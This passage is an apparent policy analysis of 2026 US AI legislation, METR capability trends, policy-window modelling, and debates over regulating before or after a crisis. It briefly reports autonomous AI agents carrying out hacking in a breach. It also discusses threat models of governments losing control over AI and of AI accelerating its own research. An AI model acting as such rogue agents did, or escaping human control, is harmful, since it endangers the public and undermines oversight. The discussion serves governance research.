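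In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off serious alarm by resigning and warning publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks said his departure was the main reason three senators were negotiating a safety bill. OpenAI began urging members of Congress to act at once, and California's governor signed two AI safety laws, one of which provides for independent assessments of new frontier models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

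The resignation moved senators more than a break-in at a real company, possibly because the breach had prepared them for the warning. That would fit the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite on experience built up over several events. Hawley and Blumenthal made this connection themselves in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that the recent hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do.

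### The September bills

By the middle of the month Congress had a crowded field of proposals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists most of them:

- The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan in the House, would require audits and risk assessments that depended on a developer's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
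- Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act had a rival in the Senate, where Republican John Kennedy wanted companies to build in an emergency shutdown that they, and not the government, would control.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the federal standards institute develop ways to find, track and control AI agents.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on "superintelligence", by which they meant, roughly, systems that match or exceed human abilities or could overpower people.
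- Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were still negotiating. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as summarised by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Some of these proposals predate the breach. WLRN dates the Frontier Act to July, but Kelley (2026) covered Obernolte and Trahan's proposal in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was even older.

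Klobuchar's group had the most powerful sponsors, since Thune led the Senate majority and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. People close to the talks thought its bill was the only safety bill with a realistic chance before the November elections. WLRN calls the bill revived, so the senators had earlier work to build on, but they hadn't agreed on a text. The finished bills lacked such powerful sponsors. This is probably the episode's most useful detail for advocates who prepare drafts, because a draft helps much less if the people who control the timetable haven't already agreed to it.

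The House was due to leave after the week of 14 September and return only after the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, and Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". On the 16th Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it. He worried that the bill's broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

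The same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. Kennedy had told them that passing a fuller AI bill by then "would be impossible". By 28 September, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

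People had not lost interest in AI, although Downs's issue-attention cycle would suggest that they had once they saw the costs of acting. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, as reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters wanted the government to write new rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). But little of the session was left, and the president and the Speaker did not want to use the remaining time to act on AI.

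Congress has acted quickly under divided government before. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes how George W. Bush worked with congressional Democrats during the financial crisis and Trump did the same during COVID-19. In both cases the president wanted the money he requested, whereas in September 2026 the president thought the AI emergency was invented.

### The White House accord

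On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. AP reports that the text left open the possibility of regulation later.

The dates don't support the conclusion that the accord killed the Senate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the breakdown before 5 a.m. Washington time on the day of the signing. The senators may have known that the accord was coming, but nothing in the public record shows that it changed their minds.

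The more plausible worry is that legislators who dislike regulation can now answer anxious voters by pointing to the voluntary accord and asking for time to see whether it works. The voluntary standards the White House had been negotiating since June may have served the same purpose during the summer.

The accord did not immediately calm the Senate. At a hearing the next day, Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge, saying that companies could decide to stop being morally bound. Andy Kim, a Democrat, said that voluntary measures couldn't protect critical infrastructure. But *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the senators left without agreeing on what to do next. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for the damage their agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that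 he also attacked AI executives who asked for regulation while supporting measures that he said would exempt them from antitrust law and let them help write the rules.

The 2023 promises suggest that voluntary deals do not always replace binding rules, since Biden's executive order followed three months later. A president who wants binding rules can treat a voluntary deal as a first step, but Trump had shown no sign of wanting such rules.

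### The November elections and data centres

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

AI clearly mattered in the campaign, though it is hard to say how much. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, but reports differ on what the issue was. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes a question about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes a question about AI and data centres together. If the pollsters asked about both at once, the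 56% could include people worried about rogue AI as well as people worried about higher electricity bills. Voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher among their concerns.

Voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and chose new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. The results were more limited than the wave of bans most headlines suggested. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out that many of the measures apply only above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts of power demand, or for a limited period, such as 180 days.

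Hardly any of this was about frontier safety. The best evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 American adults. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the survey's researchers, reports that 65% of respondents opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. When people were asked to explain their views in their own words, environmental damage came up most often, at 28%. Another 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, which is still very different from wanting independent tests of frontier models. A town's cap on a data centre's power demand doesn't require anyone to test a model before release, and the developer may build in another state instead.

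The two issues are still connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters tend to oppose local data centres. The elections also put Democrats in charge of the committees that handle frontier bills. Anger about electricity could therefore help a safety law indirectly, by changing who sets the agenda, but it could also leave less room on the agenda for one. Two days after the elections, Schumer promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up an energy-permitting bill with protections for ratepayers, a level of support that no frontier safety bill has come near.

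### Chip controls in the lame-duck session

The closest thing to a textbook policy window in this record opened on another AI issue during the 2026 lame-duck session, when the outgoing Congress met between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's AI chips, has faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China.

Congress already had three bills on the subject. One would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, another would require exported chips to carry a tracking mechanism, and the third would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines. By 11 November all three were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which had been under negotiation for months, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House's version had nothing comparable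 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The scandal gave sponsors in both parties a reason to demand that the final bill keep all three. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang.

A similar measure had failed a year earlier. Republican Senator Jim Banks tried to use the same annual bill to give American companies first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have the provision removed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* covers both attempts. Banks had a draft and a bill to attach it to both times, so the difference in 2026 was mostly political. The comparison is imperfect because the scandal and the Democratic victory came within a week of each other, the new measures are different,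 and the White House helped write part of one. Congress also still had to pass the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

On 16 November, without waiting for the vote, the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

### Scheduled and unscheduled openings

The table compares the episodes. The last column is partly a matter of judgement, since attention has no official start or end.

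| Episode | Trigger | Proposals then available | What was adopted | How long attention lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First opening, 2023 | ChatGPT, then the open letters | An unfinished EU AI Act; calls for a pause and for licensing | EU duties on general-purpose models; the US executive order; the Bletchley declaration; two testing institutes | About a year at its height |
| Turn to competitiveness, 2024–25 | Trump's return to office; DeepSeek | Plans for investment and lighter regulation | The end of Biden's order; a Paris declaration without the US or Britain | Until mid-2026, and still the White House's view |
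| Second opening, July–September 2026 | The Hugging Face breach; Coxon's resignation; Amodei's essay | The Frontier Act, a federal testing bill, kill-switch bills and an unfinished Senate draft | No federal safety law; two California laws; a voluntary accord | Eleven weeks from disclosure to accord; public concern continued |
| Elections, November 2026 | A fixed date; anger about data centres | 41 local measures | 40 sets of local limits or requirements; Democratic majorities in Congress | Built up through 2026 and still high in December |
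| Nvidia scandal, October–December 2026 | Press reports about Huang | Three chip bills | A Commerce Department rule; the bills cleared for the final defence bill, but not yet law | Five weeks by 4 December |

Nobody had time to plan for the breach, and Congress had little time to respond. Hugging Face disclosed it 110 days before an election, with two long recesses in between. If the same breach had happened in February 2027, Congress would have had most of a year to respond. Advocates can plan years ahead for elections, the end of a session and the annual defence bill. Their opponents can also plan around these dates, as Nvidia did in 2025.

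Legislators got furthest with binding national or international rules on the AI industry in two cases, the EU's rules on general-purpose models and the American chip controls. In both, a shock arrived while a larger bill was already heading for a vote, so supporters could amend or defend an existing text instead of finding time for a new one. In September 2026 the frontier safety bills also had a shock to draw attention to them, but there was no larger bill heading for a vote that they could be added to. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the European rules took a year of hard bargaining after the shock. Still, the two cases suggest that advocates should know which bills must pass in the coming year as well as what they want to put in them.

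### Plans for the 120th Congress

The next scheduled opening is 3 January 2027, when the new Congress takes office. Democrats will control the agenda, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need support from at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto anything they pass. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

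Such majorities are possible on some subjects: senators voted 73 to 25 on the energy bill, though only to debate it. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats might put AI rules into bills that must pass every year. Sanders hopes to persuade Trump himself, who "changes his mind every day".

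Democrats don't yet agree on what to pass. Trahan published a revised outline of the Frontier Act on 19 November. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, whereas the June proposal would have displaced state laws for three years. It would also widen incident reporting and make companies disclose when they use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. That might please more Democrats, but she could lose the Republican co-author of the best-developed bill in the House, and she needs Republican votes in this Congress.

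*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows that the other plans differ widely. Lieu will again push his kill-switch bill, which would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Warner wants the federal standards institute to run a process for testing models. Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the people who built or operated the agents. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Ro Khanna, one of its co-sponsors, plans a separate bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

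They also disagree about who should write the law. Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI so the Senate can handle the subject in one place, and Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with the House. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a new panel in the House to protect their jurisdiction. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", although he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hadn't taken a side.

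On 4 December, AP reported no consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law or whether that law should override state laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their bills with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education about AI. That might get a law past Trump, but frontier safety isn't one of those topics.

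Some members of Congress are already preparing for the next AI incident. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to help write bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus would also call on its members' contacts in industry and intelligence, work out what happened and advise Congress on how to respond. Democrats told Reuters that control of the committees would let them advance proposals, make executives testify and build support for action in case AI systems cause real harm.

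## How fast capability change alters the value of preparing

Even if the new Congress passes an AI law in 2027, companies may not have to comply until 2028 or later. How much that delay matters depends on how far AI models advance in the meantime. It therefore helps to measure lead times in model progress as well as in months.

### Lead times measured in doublings

The best-known measure of that progress is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long skilled people need for each one. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

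The time horizon doubles every 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, every 131 days (a little over four months) if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports a doubling time of four months.

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI law in July 2026, and the audits it requires start in 2028. If they start in January, the wait is about 18 months, or 4.5 doublings at a rate of one every four months. If that trend held, the first auditors would face models with time horizons about 22 times as long as those of the models on sale when the governor signed. The factor would be about 7 at the slowest of METR's three rates and about 70 at the fastest.

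Because growth compounds, halving the lead time reduces the capability growth over that period by more than half. In the earlier hypothetical example, preparation cut the lead time from 24 months to 12. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in 24 months but only eightfold in 12.

Risk need not rise 22-fold when the time horizon does. A model might learn to finish a month-long programming project and still be no help to somebody making a weapon, while a small improvement might be enough for a model to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and whether defenders have equally good tools. The main lesson of the arithmetic is that an audit method designed for 2026 models may not suit those of 2028.

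### How far to trust the trend

METR's data is weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR estimated the time for 26 of those instead of measuring it. Its range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 170 to 729 minutes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much this matters by adding uncertainty about the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring for the Illinois calculation, which uses only the doubling time, but it's a problem for any law that applies to models above a stated time horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling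 time could be wrong too.

The trend also describes one particular kind of work, tasks that a computer can mark. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has shown that the four-month doubling extends to this kind of judgement.

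Forecasts of AI capabilities have gone out of date quickly. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. About a month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at around 12 hours, and the forecast already looked too low with most of the year left.

### A simple model of random windows

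A small model can show how speed changes the value of preparing. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are assumptions.

Suppose policy windows open at random, on average *r* times a year. A measure has a lead time of *L* years and must be working within *T* years to do any good. A window that opens less than *L* years before the deadline comes too late, so only windows that open in the first *T* − *L* years are useful. The chance that at least one opens in that period is 1 − exp(−*r*(*T* − *L*)), or zero if *T* is shorter than *L*.

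Suppose windows open once every two years on average, so *r* is 0.5, and preparation cuts the lead time from two years to six months.

| Years until the measure must work | Chance of success with a two-year lead time | Chance with a six-month lead time | Gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 99% | 1 percentage point |
| 3 | 39% | 71% | 32 points |
| 2 | 0% | 53% | 53 points |
| 0.75 | 0% | 12% | 12 points |

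With ten years left, preparation hardly matters, because several windows will probably open and even an unprepared government will be able to use one. Preparation helps most when the time left equals an unprepared government's lead time, here two years. With less time than that, even a prepared government may fail to act in time, and with less than six months it can't. Faster AI progress therefore first raises the value of preparing a measure and then lowers it. When progress is fastest, only measures already in force are useful, because they don't need a window.

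Nobody knows the deadline. A planner who thought the four deadlines in the table were equally likely would expect preparation to add about 24 points.

The model also bears on the disagreement between people who want to draft laws now and those, like Holly Elmore, who want to persuade the public first. Persuasion can be modeled as making windows open more often. With three years left and a two-year lead time, doubling the rate of windows raises the chance of success from 39% to 63%, a little less than faster preparation achieves. With two years left, doubling the rate adds nothing unless faster preparation has also shortened the lead time, in which case it raises the chance from 53% to 78%. On these assumptions, the two kinds of work help each other.

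The model leaves out how long a window stays open, which can determine whether a bill passes. It assumes that windows open at random, although elections and the annual defence bill come on known dates. It also assumes that they open at a constant rate, whereas more capable AI systems may cause more alarming incidents and so open windows more often, just as the time left gets shorter. It does not account for opponents preparing too, or for a measure passing but being badly designed. Finally, it leaves out the possibility that governments could extend the deadline by slowing AI development, if they still have the means to do so.

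### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Governments may not always be able to restrain AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave them unable to do so even if they all wanted to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) had already called for preparing an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, before there was the political will to use it.

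Barnett wants to keep it possible for states to limit training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. States would ban training runs above a set amount. To enforce the ban, they would gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research that undermined the limit and check each other's compliance. Barnett prefers to control training because training can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a handful can run the finished model.

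He describes 15 pathways by which governments could lose this ability, divides them into four groups and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance fails | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Developers or states defeat the monitoring of chips |
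| Training limits stop working | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Catastrophically dangerous models appear | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases models that can run autonomously | | |
| Restraint becomes politically unfeasible | | Society depends on AI; geopolitics changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats to enforce the rules lack credibility |

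All five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse are technical, and three of the four reversible ones are political. A trained model, for example, is hard to eliminate because the weights of the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Even a government that had deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove it to a rival.

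Barnett's reliance on compute limits is the easiest assumption to test. He cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Over the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and its audits, it would fall by a factor of between 5 and roughly 460. A limit that was right at signing could be far too loose by the time it took effect, and the range is too wide for anyone to correct for this in advance.

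Barnett acknowledges that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. To restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would also probably need to restrict research. Barnett's argument that the first steps, such as tracking chips, would cost relatively little today is plausible, but using the ability they preserve to restrain AI would cost far more.

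The ratings also cover whether governments could reverse a development, but not how long that would take. If a state refused inspections for five years before agreeing to them, time horizons would have doubled 15 times at the four-month rate, and the reversal might come too late to be useful. Company influence can weaken faster, as Nvidia's did between the defence bills of 2025 and 2026. One of the 2026 chip bills would require a tracking mechanism similar to something Barnett recommends, but it wouldn't help locate the chips Nvidia has already sold.

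Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also broad enough to cover any model that somebody could modify to help build a harmful successor, so some existing models might qualify. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return for any pathway and concludes that governments should act early. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the same uncertainty makes his claim that the window is closing hard to check, because the point of no return may already have passed unnoticed.

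Governments also stand to lose only some of their options. Barnett says his measures are less useful for governments willing to accept lower assurance, for example by relying on legal liability or company reports. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would still be possible after most of the developments on his list, even if it could no longer protect people from the worst of them.

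### Prepared texts go out of date

The scope of a draft law can become obsolete, as can its compute limits. The EU, for example, had to add duties on general-purpose models to the AI Act two years after the first draft.

Tests become outdated even faster. METR released its expanded set of tasks at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of the tasks. A law that named this test would have needed amending sooner than most legislatures could have held a hearing on the change.

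The danger can also move outside what the law covers. Most AI laws focus on models that companies release, but companies now use their newest models internally first, often to help build the next ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examined reporting rules that were only about a year old, including the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 and the EU's code of practice. They found that these rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies should report.

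Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that rules which try to anticipate every contingency don't suit AI. They prefer open-ended standards that let regulators respond to new information. Some existing frameworks already allow for change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its AI risk framework a "living document" and gives it version numbers, and the EU can change parts of the AI Act without passing a new law. President Biden's executive order on AI was even easier to update, but that also made it easy for President Trump to revoke.

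Broad wording in a law carries risks, as the bulk collection of phone records under the PATRIOT Act showed, but it also let the Treasury switch to buying bank shares in 2008. Drafters who want this flexibility have to trust the officials who will later apply the law.

An out-of-date draft is still worth having, as the EU's was in 2023. An agency's power to demand information from developers will probably stay useful through several generations of models, while a list of required tests may be outdated within one.

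Drafts therefore need updating. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, revised the Frontier Act after only five months, adding a duty to disclose AI-led development. In the model above, if a prepared government has two years left but discovers that its draft needs six more months of work, its lead time rises from six months to a year, and its chance of success falls from 53% to 39%.

### If AI speeds up its own development

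The calculations so far assume a constant rate of progress. Chan and Winter's paper, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, considers a much faster case. In this case, an intelligence explosion, AI causes a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would do more and more of the research needed to build better AI systems, which would then do still more of it.

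Their model of this feedback uses *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour. Quality improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software provides proportionally more labour, so *E* rises in step with *A*. The growth rate of *A* then depends on *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating. If it is smaller, progress slows down.

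Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At that speed, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

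Illinois allowed 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits. If a government passed a similar law on the day AI systems took over all AI research, the model implies that progress would already be ten times faster when the audits began.

The estimates behind this result are weak. In two of the three fields, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. The data come from years in which companies also bought far more computing power, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues note that other factors could also slow progress, since experiments need chips, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Whether chips would limit an explosion depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and there isn't enough evidence to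 tell.

Some acceleration may have begun already. METR worked for eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

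Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Since this depends on somebody noticing the evidence in time, they want policymakers to consider making companies report, among other things, how much of their research AI systems do. They also suggest that governments plan for emergencies, such as a loss of control over AI systems, and agree with data-centre operators on how to pause particular research work. Governments could also use AI in their own policy work to respond faster in general.

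AI could help officials draft documents or compare a thousand public comments, but it will do less to speed up a committee vote, a court challenge or the hiring of inspectors. Chan and colleagues describe the same problem in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people still have to manufacture and inject a vaccine, while a virus spreads by itself. They add that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Governments may therefore gain more by completing the slow steps early than by speeding up the quick ones.

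Emergency powers can also do harm, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to pause AI research could use that power against every company except its favourite. Several of the authors work for companies that such powers would affect, which is a reason to read the proposals carefully, although most of the proposals would add to those companies' obligations.

### If progress is slower

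Technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed case that measures such as METR's exaggerate AI capabilities. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their models succeed at real internal work. On Naam's reading, the models reach 80% success only on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his figures, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

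The gap between performance on real work and on benchmarks matters less than it seems if both grow at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the growth rate is lower too. He finds that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Continued slower growth would directly undermine the Illinois calculation, but five months at one company is a short record.

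An 80% success rate is also a standard for useful work. An attacker can often fail many times and still succeed, especially with many agents trying at once, as about 1,200 did in the Hugging Face incident. A model may therefore be reliable enough for a criminal even if OpenAI's researchers find it too unreliable for their work.

Other evidence points to a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast trend since 2024 will probably weaken in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing budget, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration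 at Anthropic. Both this finding and METR's may be right, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute.

Slower progress would keep drafts usable for longer and give legislators more evidence before they had to vote. Whether it makes preparing more valuable depends on how much time there was to begin with. In the simple model, the gain from preparing falls from 32 points to 1 if slower progress moves the deadline from three years to ten, but rises from 12 points to 53 if it moves the deadline from nine months to two years. So if Naam turns out to be right, people who believe AI is moving too fast for new laws to matter should put more effort into preparing them.

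## Whether to legislate before a crisis or wait for evidence

Having a draft ready doesn't commit anyone to passing it. People who agree about how fast AI is improving still disagree about whether legislatures should act before it does serious damage. Some would rely on existing law until someone demonstrates harm, and others would build the government's ability to regulate but hold off on most rules. A third group wants binding rules as soon as there is a chance to pass them, and a fourth wants to restrict frontier development immediately.

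### Relying on existing law

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer advocates "permissionless innovation", also the title of his 2014 book. Under this approach, people should be free to try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. Existing law still applies, so a company that defrauds its customers is liable whether or not it used AI to do it. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), Thierer would limit government's role in AI to enforcing those laws and encouraging self-regulation, for instance through voluntary standards.

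Winter and Bullock disagree with Thierer but explain the appeal of this view well. Strict rules on nuclear power arguably kept cheap, clean electricity off the market, and they think the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Legislators rarely hear about such harms because nobody can identify the people an unbuilt power station would have saved.

Waiting for evidence makes most sense if AI changes the world slowly. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, describes the view that even a technology as important as electricity takes decades to transform society. At that pace, courts and agencies would have time to deal with harms as they appeared.

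Courts can sometimes address new kinds of harm under existing law. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm that infected 5–10% of all internet-connected machines within a day, and prosecutors won a conviction under a two-year-old computer fraud law. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that convicting Morris didn't repair the weaknesses his worm had exposed.

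Winter and Bullock's main objection is that the approach only works if AI never becomes very powerful. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and a transformative AI system might have comparable military uses. This is a good argument for regulating at some point, but it doesn't establish when a legislature should start.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock's own answer is to prepare now and regulate later. They want to preserve optionality, the ability to choose a course of action later. Their argument has four assumptions:

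- There is a real possibility that AI will bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
- A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

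They argue that if these are true, governments should avoid overregulating for now but spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing. They propose measures in eight areas.

| Area | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Make developers send sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish the rest, then add independent audits |
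| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law |
| Information sharing | Let developers exchange safety information without breaking antitrust law; share test results between agencies and with allies |
| Flexible rules | Let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition; use if-then commitments |
| Testing | Give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in statute and more money; support independent testers |
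| Security | Write voluntary standards for protecting model weights, and make federal contractors follow them |
| Hiring | Recruit more experts than current work requires; keep a reserve corps from industry for emergencies |
| State laws | Override them only after deciding what federal policy will replace them |

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They point to the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials punished a domestic company by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime.

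Winter and Bullock also claim that these measures would put only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to email the department once every few months, and the companies didn't object to the basic idea. But running the safety tests described in the email costs more than sending it, and they concede that audits cost more than reports. The total is probably small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but they don't estimate it.
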